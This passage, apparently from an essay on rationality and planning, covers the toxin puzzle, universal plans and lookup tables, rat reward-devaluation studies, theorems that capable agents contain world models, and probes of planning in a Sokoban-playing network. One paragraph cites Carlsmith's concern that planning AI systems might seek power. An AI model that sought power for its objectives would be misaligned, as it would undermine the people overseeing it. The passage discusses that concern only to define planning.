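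Her argument relies on an agent that limits the beliefs it forms and predicts its own future choices only when its goals give it a reason to. Before putting money in a fund with a stiff penalty for early withdrawal, it considers whether it is likely to need the money soon. If withdrawal were free, it wouldn't consider this. The agent overlooks nothing that matters to its goals, so it is hard to call it irrational. Yet it will sometimes form intentions it won't carry out, which it would have realised with a moment's thought.

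Andreou applies this to a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You get the money before it's time to drink, so tomorrow you will have no reason to drink. Many philosophers conclude that a rational agent would foresee this and so couldn't form the intention. Andreou replies that the agent that economises on beliefs has no reason to look that far ahead. Forming the intention pays whether or not the agent later drinks, so it forms the intention and collects the money.

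She admits that this may not work for an agent that always has the correct theory of rationality in mind, since that agent would be sure it wasn't going to drink. But she thinks ordinary people skip such predictions all the time. She often decides to watch one television programme before bed without asking herself whether she will stop at one. Staying up late would do little harm, and she would rather do that than watch nothing. The viewer in the earlier example did need to make the prediction, because they preferred no episodes to two.

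The same distinction applies to the delayed prize. The naive agent lost 0.5 by buying a map for a trip it then abandoned, so predicting its own choice would have been worthwhile. If the map had been free, the agent would have lost nothing by planning the trip, and any effort spent on the prediction would have been wasted.

This argument is only against requiring thorough planning, so rationality might still require some planning. Andreou assumes that instrumentally rational agents have conscious goals and reason well about them, which the habit agent doesn't do. But anyone who makes planning part of rationality now has to say how much planning it requires. The natural answer is as much as is worth the effort, and that already follows from maximising expected utility.

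### A row for every situation

The most common practical argument for planning is about memory:

1. An agent whose best action depends on n yes-or-no facts may face 2ⁿ different situations.
2. Unless it works out what to do on the spot, it needs an action in store for every one of them.
3. No agent has room for that many once n is large.
4. So an agent that does well in a complicated world must work out some of its actions as it goes.

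For 30 facts, the table has 1,073,741,824 rows. For 300, Pollock estimates that it has about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe.

In the 1980s, some robotics researchers proposed doing without planning at run time. The computer scientist Marcel Schoppers introduced the term "universal plan" for a rule that assigns an action to every situation the agent could be in. His example was a robot stacking blocks near a baby that keeps knocking them over. An ordinary plan fails as soon as the baby moves a block, but a universal plan already includes an action for the new arrangement. A universal plan is therefore a complete policy worked out in advance, and its actions don't include stopping to think.

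Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, attacked this idea in 1989 with a counting argument. Suppose that a robot has n yes-or-no sensors and a switches for its actions, and that a circuit of g simple logic gates connects them. There are (2^a)^(2^n) possible universal plans, but at most

16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of that size. There have to be at least as many circuits as plans if every plan is to have its own, so the number of gates must grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. With 30 sensors and a single switch, the formula gives about 20 million gates, which would fit easily on a modern chip. With 60 sensors it gives about 10¹⁶, which would not.

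The usual reply is that this counts all the possible plans, and nearly all of them are useless. A typical one assigns actions to situations at random, while the plans we want have some structure. Suppose there are 30 keys, each of which may or may not be on its hook, and only one fits the door. A table listing an action for every combination has over a billion rows, but the rule "fetch the right key if it is there, and otherwise take the coin" fits on one line. *Intelligent Agents* makes the same point about the printed tables of square roots that engineers once used, which a five-line program has replaced.

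One of Pollock's examples supports this reply. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that tells a robot arm to remove it. Each removed block earns $100, each push costs $2, and there are 300 turns. Half the blocks are greasy, and a push removes a greasy block only one time in ten. A state specifies which blocks are greasy and which are still there, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible states. Yet everyone Pollock asked quickly saw that the best plan is to push every button once. The first push on a block succeeds with probability 0.55 and is worth $53 on average, and a second is worth only $2.50. None of the planning programs he had surveyed could solve the problem. Pollock takes this as evidence that agents should make small plans instead of universal ones, but it also shows that a very short rule can replace a table that lists an action for every state.

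Ginsberg accepts that structure can help but doubts that it usually will. A robot stacking nine blocks to spell "fruitcake" has to deal with more than 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson, another computer scientist, wrote a universal plan for this, but he gave the robot sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move next. Ginsberg objects that such sensors do most of the planning. He also doubts that a compact rule could cope with the baby's interference. A person who had rebuilt the stack several times might carry both blocks at once or shut the baby in the bathroom, and the choice could depend on whose baby it was.

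Others settled for less than a complete plan. Philip Agre and David Chapman accepted a rule that would sometimes choose badly, and used it to play a video game, where speed matters more than always choosing well. Nilsson allowed some entries to specify planning as the action. Ginsberg does not object to the video game, and says that preparing for every likely situation may well be practical. But an agent that meets an unlikely one must either plan or accept the gaps its designers left.

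Ginsberg himself raises a further difficulty with the counting argument. A computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so it can't produce most of the possible policies either. He answers only that people manage to work out what to do, and that a machine could presumably copy them.

A better answer is that a planner can use time in place of memory. Ginsberg's circuits respond at once, whereas a planner can reuse the same few gates many times. Suppose the prize is somewhere in a building with 30 doors, any of which may be locked today. The best first step may depend on all 30, and a short rule that gives that step immediately might be hard to find. But a map of the building and a method for trying out routes need very little memory.

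So the argument gives a good reason to expect planning in agents that face many situations, have little memory, and have time to think. It doesn't favour backward reasoning, because searching forwards would also save memory. It also doesn't show that an agent with room for a lookup table would be irrational to use one.

### Planners that don't maximise

Even if rational agents had to plan, planning wouldn't necessarily make them utility maximisers. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deliberately separates planning from utility maximisation. He wants to identify the AI systems that might seek power because it would help them achieve their objectives, and he thinks the relevant feature is what he calls agentic planning. A system has this feature if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.

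The definition doesn't require a particular method. Carlsmith's examples include chaining backwards from a desired result and searching through possible sequences of actions. He also says he isn't assuming that it helps to think of such a system as maximising expected utility. Its objectives needn't be simple or constant, and it needn't plan all the time. It must do something close enough to using a model to choose actions for their results that we can predict its behaviour on that basis.

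Carlsmith counts MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, as a planner. He excludes thermostats and robots that twitch at random. He also excludes systems that write plans without using them to choose what to do, such as a language model that is only asked for a business plan.

Setting this definition beside expected utility shows how far the two come apart:

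| Agent | Agentic planner? | Expected utility maximiser? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward searcher | Yes | Yes |
| Habit agent, while the key stays good | No, because it would fetch the key even with the door open | Yes, on the behavioural reading |
| Agent that works backwards and judges every plan by its worst result | Yes | No, because it takes the coin however reliable the key is |
| Twitching robot | No | Only if its utility function may refer to its own twitches |

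A complete lookup table is harder to classify. If it had the right row for an open door, a missing key and every other change, we could predict its behaviour well by treating it as a planner. Carlsmith's test is whether such predictions work, so it seems he would have to count the table as a planner.

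## What flexible behaviour requires

A lookup table can behave like a planner only if its designer foresaw every change and included an entry for each. The habit agent has no such entries, so changing the room reveals that it cannot plan.

### Changing the lock

Suppose the caretaker fits a new lock to the prize's door, so that the key now opens only a broom cupboard. He tells the forward searcher and the habit agent before they start. Fetching the key and trying the prize's door is now worth −1. The forward searcher changes one item in its world model, tries out its sequences again and takes the coin. The habit agent's stored values change only with what happens on its own trips, so it still has 8 for fetching the key and 9 for holding it, and it sets off as usual. With the learning rate at 0.5, as before, its values then fall like this:

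| After wasted trip | Stored value of fetching the key | Stored value of holding the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.75 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.81 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The first trip doesn't lower the value of fetching the key, because the agent updates that value before it finds out that the door won't open. The value drops below the coin's 1 only after the fifth trip. Each trip earns the agent −1 instead of 1, so by then it has lost 10 units. A learning rate of 0.1 would keep the agent from overreacting when a good key fails by chance, but the agent would then waste 28 trips.

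Spoiling the prize has the same effect. If a spoiled prize is worth 0, the habit agent's numbers change exactly as before, while the forward searcher takes the coin as soon as it learns that the prize is spoiled.

The difference is much smaller if the caretaker says nothing. The forward searcher sets off too, because its model still gives the key a 0.9 chance of working. Suppose it had allowed a 1% chance that somebody would change the lock. One failure raises this to 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%. The key's chance of working is then about 8%, below the break-even 20%, so the agent takes the coin after three wasted trips instead of five. To separate the two agents clearly, we need to inform them of the change in some way other than letting them fail.

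An agent can maximise utility in one environment but fail to do so across many. Suppose the caretaker announces each morning whether it is an ordinary day, a day with the new lock or a day with a spoiled prize, and that all three are equally likely. The habit agent always fetches the key, which gets 8, −1 and −1, an average of 2. The forward searcher gets 8, 1 and 1, an average of 3.33. No policy beats the habit agent's on ordinary days, so someone who watched only on those days would call it a utility maximiser, at least on the behavioural reading, even though it isn't one over all three kinds of day.

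A designer could repair the habit agent by giving it separate stored values for each announcement, at least while there are only three.

### Rats in the same position

Psychologists have run versions of this test on rats for about a century. In the 1920s, many thought that animals learn only by strengthening responses that are followed by a reward, which would make every rat a habit agent. Tolman and Honzik (1930) tested this in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*. Hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. One group found food at the end every day and another never did. A third group found nothing for ten days, then food from the eleventh day on.

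For the first ten days, the third group made many more wrong turns than the group that was getting food. On the twelfth day, after a single meal in the maze, it made about as few as that group. The rats had apparently learned the layout while they had nothing to gain from it. Psychologists call this latent learning.

A rat that learned by the TD(0) rule couldn't have improved so fast, because one meal would have improved the stored value of the last choice point and left the other 13 unchanged. Other rules pass a reward back along the whole run at once, but they would also reward the wrong turns the rat had made that day. But even the rats that never found food made somewhat fewer wrong turns as the days went by, perhaps because getting out of the maze was a small reward.

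Adams and Dickinson (1981) did the reverse in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation*, by taking away the value of a reward after rats had learned to work for it. Rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then paired one of the foods with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. For some rats this was the food they had earned, and for others it was the free food. Finally, the rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

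Leaving out the food at this stage stops the rats from learning, by pressing the lever, that it now leads to something nasty. A rat that relied on stored values would therefore have had no reason to press less. But the rats made ill by the food they had earned pressed less than the rats made ill by the free food. Illness alone can't explain this difference, because both groups had been ill.

Rats can also behave like the habit agent. In a 1982 follow-up, Adams found that rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less once the food made them ill, whereas rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before. This suggests that practice turns planned actions into habits, though the amount of practice may not be the only factor. De Wit and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts to produce such a shift in people.

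In *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, Heyes and Dickinson (1990) drew two criteria from this kind of work, and they hold that we should explain an action by beliefs and desires only if it meets both. The belief criterion, which the new lock tests, requires the action to depend on the animal's knowledge that the action brings about the outcome. The desire criterion, which the spoiled prize tests, requires the action to depend on how much the animal currently wants the outcome. The habit agent fails both until it relearns, and the rats that had earned 500 pellets failed the desire criterion.

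Some actions that look purposeful fail the belief criterion. The psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks near a food bowl that moved away twice as fast as they walked towards it, and came towards them twice as fast as they walked away. A chick could reach the food only by walking away from it. The chicks mostly kept chasing the bowl, which suggests that their approach didn't depend on having learned that approaching food got them fed.

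These criteria make the psychological reading testable. They require the agent to use what it knows about the means and how much it wants the end, but not in any particular order. A rat could meet them by starting with the lever and predicting the pellet, or by starting with the pellet and working back to the lever.

### What a policy reveals about the world

Each of the animal experiments changes one thing, but an agent that copes with many different goals might have to know much more about its surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make this precise in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that anyone who knows the policy of a sufficiently capable agent can work out approximately what each action leads to in each state.

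A goal, in their sense, is a sequence of things to bring about, or a choice between several such sequences. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a faulty machine or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent receives these steps as part of its task, so it doesn't have to derive them.

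The theorem makes four assumptions:

1. There are finitely many states and at least two actions. The chance of each next state depends only on the present state and the action, and it doesn't change over time.
2. The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.
3. The agent can see which state it is in, and its policy involves no randomness.
4. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate.

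The original room breaks the second assumption, because taking the coin ends the episode. We can fix this by having the caretaker put everything back after each attempt. The theorem assumes only that the agent is good at achieving goals, not that it satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state. If n is greater than 1, an observer who knows only the policy can find an estimate that satisfies

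|estimate − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the key, P is 0.9. If the agent always does as well as possible on goals of depth up to 51, then n is 51 and δ is 0, and the bound is √(2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 50) = √0.0036 = 0.06. The agent's policy is therefore enough to estimate the key's reliability to within 6 percentage points.

### Asking either-or questions

The observer gets this number by giving the agent goals that it can meet in two ways. It can step left and then have the key open the lock at most k times in 25 tries, or step right and then have the key open it more than k times out of 25. Such a goal has depth 51, with one step for the first move and two for each try.

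The agent can't influence how often the lock opens, so all it can do is choose the likelier alternative with its first step. The observer repeats the question with larger and larger values of k and watches for the agent to change sides:

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.24 | 0.76 | Right |
| 22 | 0.46 | 0.54 | Right |
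| 23 | 0.73 | 0.27 | Left |
| 24 | 0.93 | 0.07 | Left |

The agent switches sides at 23. Richens and colleagues subtract a half and divide by the number of trials, which gives 22.5/25 = 0.9. This estimate is exactly right by luck, but the switch always comes close to the typical number of openings, so the estimate can't be far off. The observer can do the same for every action in every state and build a complete world model.

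We can infer much less from a single goal. The habit agent fetches the key when the alternative is the coin, and if we assume that this is the best choice, we can infer only that the key works at least one time in five. The either-or goals are more informative because we can use them to shift the break-even point until it matches the true probability.

An agent that makes mistakes may switch in slightly the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.2, the agent in the table could switch only at 22 or 23. Even an agent that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate, so that δ is 0.75, reveals the key's reliability to within 0.12 at depth 51. At depth 201 the bound is back to 0.06. So the policy of an agent that pursues very long goals with even modest success must contain accurate information about the world.

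Rare events are an exception. If an event happens one time in a hundred, the bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the event's probability. An agent that behaved as if the event never happened could still meet the standard. The proof also uses only a small family of goals, so the agent needn't be good at everything for the method to work.

The theorem covers only one kind of flexibility, which is pursuing new goals in a world that stays the same. This is closer to the case where the prize is spoiled than to the one where the lock is changed. Richens and colleagues point out that, according to an earlier result by Richens and Everitt, agents that adapt to changes in their environment also need to know about causes. Suppose a lamp comes on in the same step as the caretaker oils the lock. An agent can predict both perfectly without knowing whether one causes the other. It needs that knowledge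 only if somebody might start interfering with the lamp.

### Whose probabilities these are

Savage's theorem also derives probabilities from choices, but they describe the agent's beliefs. If the uninformed agent satisfies his axioms, the result is 0.05, the probability the agent gives to the key working, which is far from the true probability. Richens and colleagues get the true probability because they assume that the agent succeeds in the real world, and an agent that thought the key worked one time in 20 would fail at the goals they set. They also show that if we assume instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own world model, the same questions can be used to recover that model, including its mistakes.

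People sometimes cite an older result, the good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970), as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. A deterministic policy could take the same action in every state, and it would be odd to call that a model.

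They tested their method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With 10,000 steps of experience, the estimates from their agents' policies were off by an average of 0.066 at goal depth 10 and 0.034 at depth 50. With only 500 steps, the average error stayed near 0.16 regardless of depth. The method worked reasonably well even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the fourth assumption.

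The extraction program was given only the agents' policies, so the experiment shows that the information in a world model can be recovered from behaviour. But these agents had learned explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents built without a world model acquire one.

### Agents that look one step ahead

At depth 1, the bound has n − 1 = 0 in the denominator, so it is uninformative. A second theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that this is a fact about agents with immediate goals rather than a weakness of the proof. Even if an agent performs perfectly on every goal that it must achieve with its next action, its policy puts no limits on the probabilities.

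To act perfectly on such goals, the agent needs to know only which action is best for each set of target states, not how good that action is. Say the agent has the key in its hand and its goal is for the door to be open in the next moment. Trying the key is the best action whether it works nine times in ten or three times in ten. The policy is the same in both cases, so an observer who sees only the policy can't tell them apart.

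The proof also considers worlds in which every action in a state has the same effects. No action is then better than any other, so every policy is perfect, whatever the probabilities are. Any policy is therefore compatible both with a world in which the lock opens nine times in ten and with one in which it never opens.

This fits the short-sighted agent. A perfect record on immediate goals is no evidence that an agent knows how likely anything is, let alone that it can combine two steps. The either-or goals are informative because the agent has to compare long runs of events, where a small difference in probability adds up to a large difference in the chance of success.

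### Chance and poor eyesight

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see their whole environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, shows that the theorem still holds under both conditions, with some loss of accuracy.

An agent that acts at random may sometimes step left and sometimes right, so the observer checks which it does more often. This works only if the failure rate is below a half, because an agent that tossed a coin over every either-or goal would always achieve at least half the best possible chance of success, yet the observer would learn nothing from its choices. For the key, with 25 trials and no failures, the new bound is about 0.13, compared with 0.06 for an agent without randomness.

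The result for partial observation is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which would seem to make it impossible to learn anything about the states. It holds because the goals in the proof have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually take the right action in the right place, and will keep doing so until it has completed all its trials. Wandering therefore works as well as any other way of getting there, and the agent only has to get its first step right.

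Cifuentes notes that the agent could achieve such a goal without knowing it, because the goals refer to the real states of the world and the agent sees only its observations. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. Penalising the agent for taking too long might also make the theorem false, since wandering would no longer be good enough.

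He also finds simpler questions that work better. The agent now chooses between having the key work r times in a row and having it fail s times in a row. For a key that works nine times in ten, the probability is 0.109 for 21 successes in a row, 0.1 for a single failure, and 0.098 for 22 successes in a row. The perfect agent therefore bets on 21 successes rather than one failure, but switches to the failure when the alternative is 22 successes. Those two choices alone are enough to infer that the key's reliability is between 0.897 and 0.901.

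The extension makes the result more general, but it also shows how little these goals have to do with navigation. They are questions about odds in the form of tasks, and if an agent always answers them correctly, we can more or less work out the odds from its answers. The theorem adds that anyone who wants an agent to succeed at every goal of a certain depth is also asking for these answers, perhaps without realising it.

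### A model that nobody consults

The theorem doesn't show that a flexible agent must use its world model to plan. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they prove the model exists in the agent's policy, but prove nothing about how the agent uses it or what the agent knows.

An enormous lookup table illustrates the gap. Suppose it has a row for every combination of goal and history, and every row contains the best action. The table meets all the assumptions, so an observer can extract the 0.9 by comparing the table's answers for k = 22 and k = 23. But no row contains the number 0.9, and the table never compares two rows. Only the observer's program turns the answers into a model.

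A real agent that succeeded at all these goals would almost certainly have to work out some of its answers, but this follows from the storage argument, not the theorem. The theorem also does not favour a direction of search, because the extraction method would work the same way on a forward searcher and a regression planner.

An agent can also have a model and fail the test. It might know exactly what every action leads to but make mistakes whenever it tried to combine those facts, as the unconnected agent does. Its policy would be too poor for the theorem to apply, although somebody who examined its internals might find the model. We have to examine an agent's internals to learn how it uses what it knows.

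### Inside an agent that plays Sokoban

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a neural network that plays Sokoban. In their version, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

The network is "model-free", meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting what actions lead to. It learned from rewards over 250 million steps of play. On each turn, it processes the board three times before moving. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the grid. On the face of it, the network is like the habit agent but much larger.

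Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict two things about each square from the 32 numbers for that square alone. One was whether the player would step onto the square later in the episode, and from which direction. The other was whether the player would push a box off it, and which way. For comparison, they trained other probes on the board itself.

The probes that read the network's activations did far better than the ones that read the board, so the network had already computed something about its future moves. Giving a probe the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores the information square by square. When the researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

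A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route and a longer one, then altered the network's activations to represent "never" on the short route and a step in the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route. They used 200 levels of each type and compared the results with those from random changes of a similar size.

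| What they tried to redirect | Layer | Success rate | Success rate with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's own path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is good evidence that the arrows help produce the network's behaviour. In every layer, the targeted changes worked better on average than the random ones, although the success of the random changes varied widely between attempts. The results are stronger for the player's path than for boxes.

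### Searching from both ends

In many examples, the arrows also show one route growing forwards from a box while another grows backwards from a target, until they meet. The network sometimes extends several routes at once, and it changes a route that turns out to be blocked or that leads to a target needed for another box. Bush and colleagues compare this to the bidirectional search that planning algorithms use to save work, with many searches running in parallel.

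A test with corridors gives more systematic evidence of the backward half of planning. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target looks like progress but blocks the way in. To detect the problem, the network has to connect the entrance with the box and target at the far end.

Bush and colleagues built 80 such levels for each of several corridor lengths and made the network wait for up to five turns before its first move. It solved at least half the levels with the shortest corridors without waiting. With the longest corridors, at 14 squares, it needed three extra turns to solve half. In the examples they drew, a route grew backwards from the far end during the wait, and the first move changed once the route reached the entrance. A search that advances a few squares at a time would need more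 time for a longer corridor, while a stored reaction to the board wouldn't obviously need it.

They also ran a test much like the changed-lock test, adding or removing walls in the middle of an episode. In all five examples in which a new wall blocked the planned route, the network found another. When removing a wall opened a shortcut, the network took it in three examples out of five and kept to the longer route in the other two. The researchers suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for improvements. These examples are illustrations, so three out of five isn't a success rate, but they show that a system can plan well enough to recover from a setback and still miss a better option.

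None of this follows from the theorem about world models, which assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other. Sokoban breaks that assumption because a box in a corner stays there. The network also has only one kind of goal, so it can't be tested with the either-or questions. The evidence that it has something like a world model comes from examining its internals.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the mechanism in more detail by partly reverse-engineering a similar Sokoban network. They found that it stores planned pushes in particular parts of its internal grid. The connections between these parts encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a learned world model. They also extend plans forwards from boxes and backwards from goals, while negative values mark obstacles. This is a different kind of evidence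 for the earlier finding, but the two papers share an author, so it isn't a fully independent replication.

It is less clear how much the Sokoban result tells us about other agents. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network with a different design, and preliminary signs in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment. They warn that Sokoban suits a search from both ends unusually well, because the boxes are obvious places to start and the targets are obvious places to work back from. They think the lesson is that an agent free to learn its own way of planning may find one that fits its task, and they don't recommend searching from both ends for agents in general.
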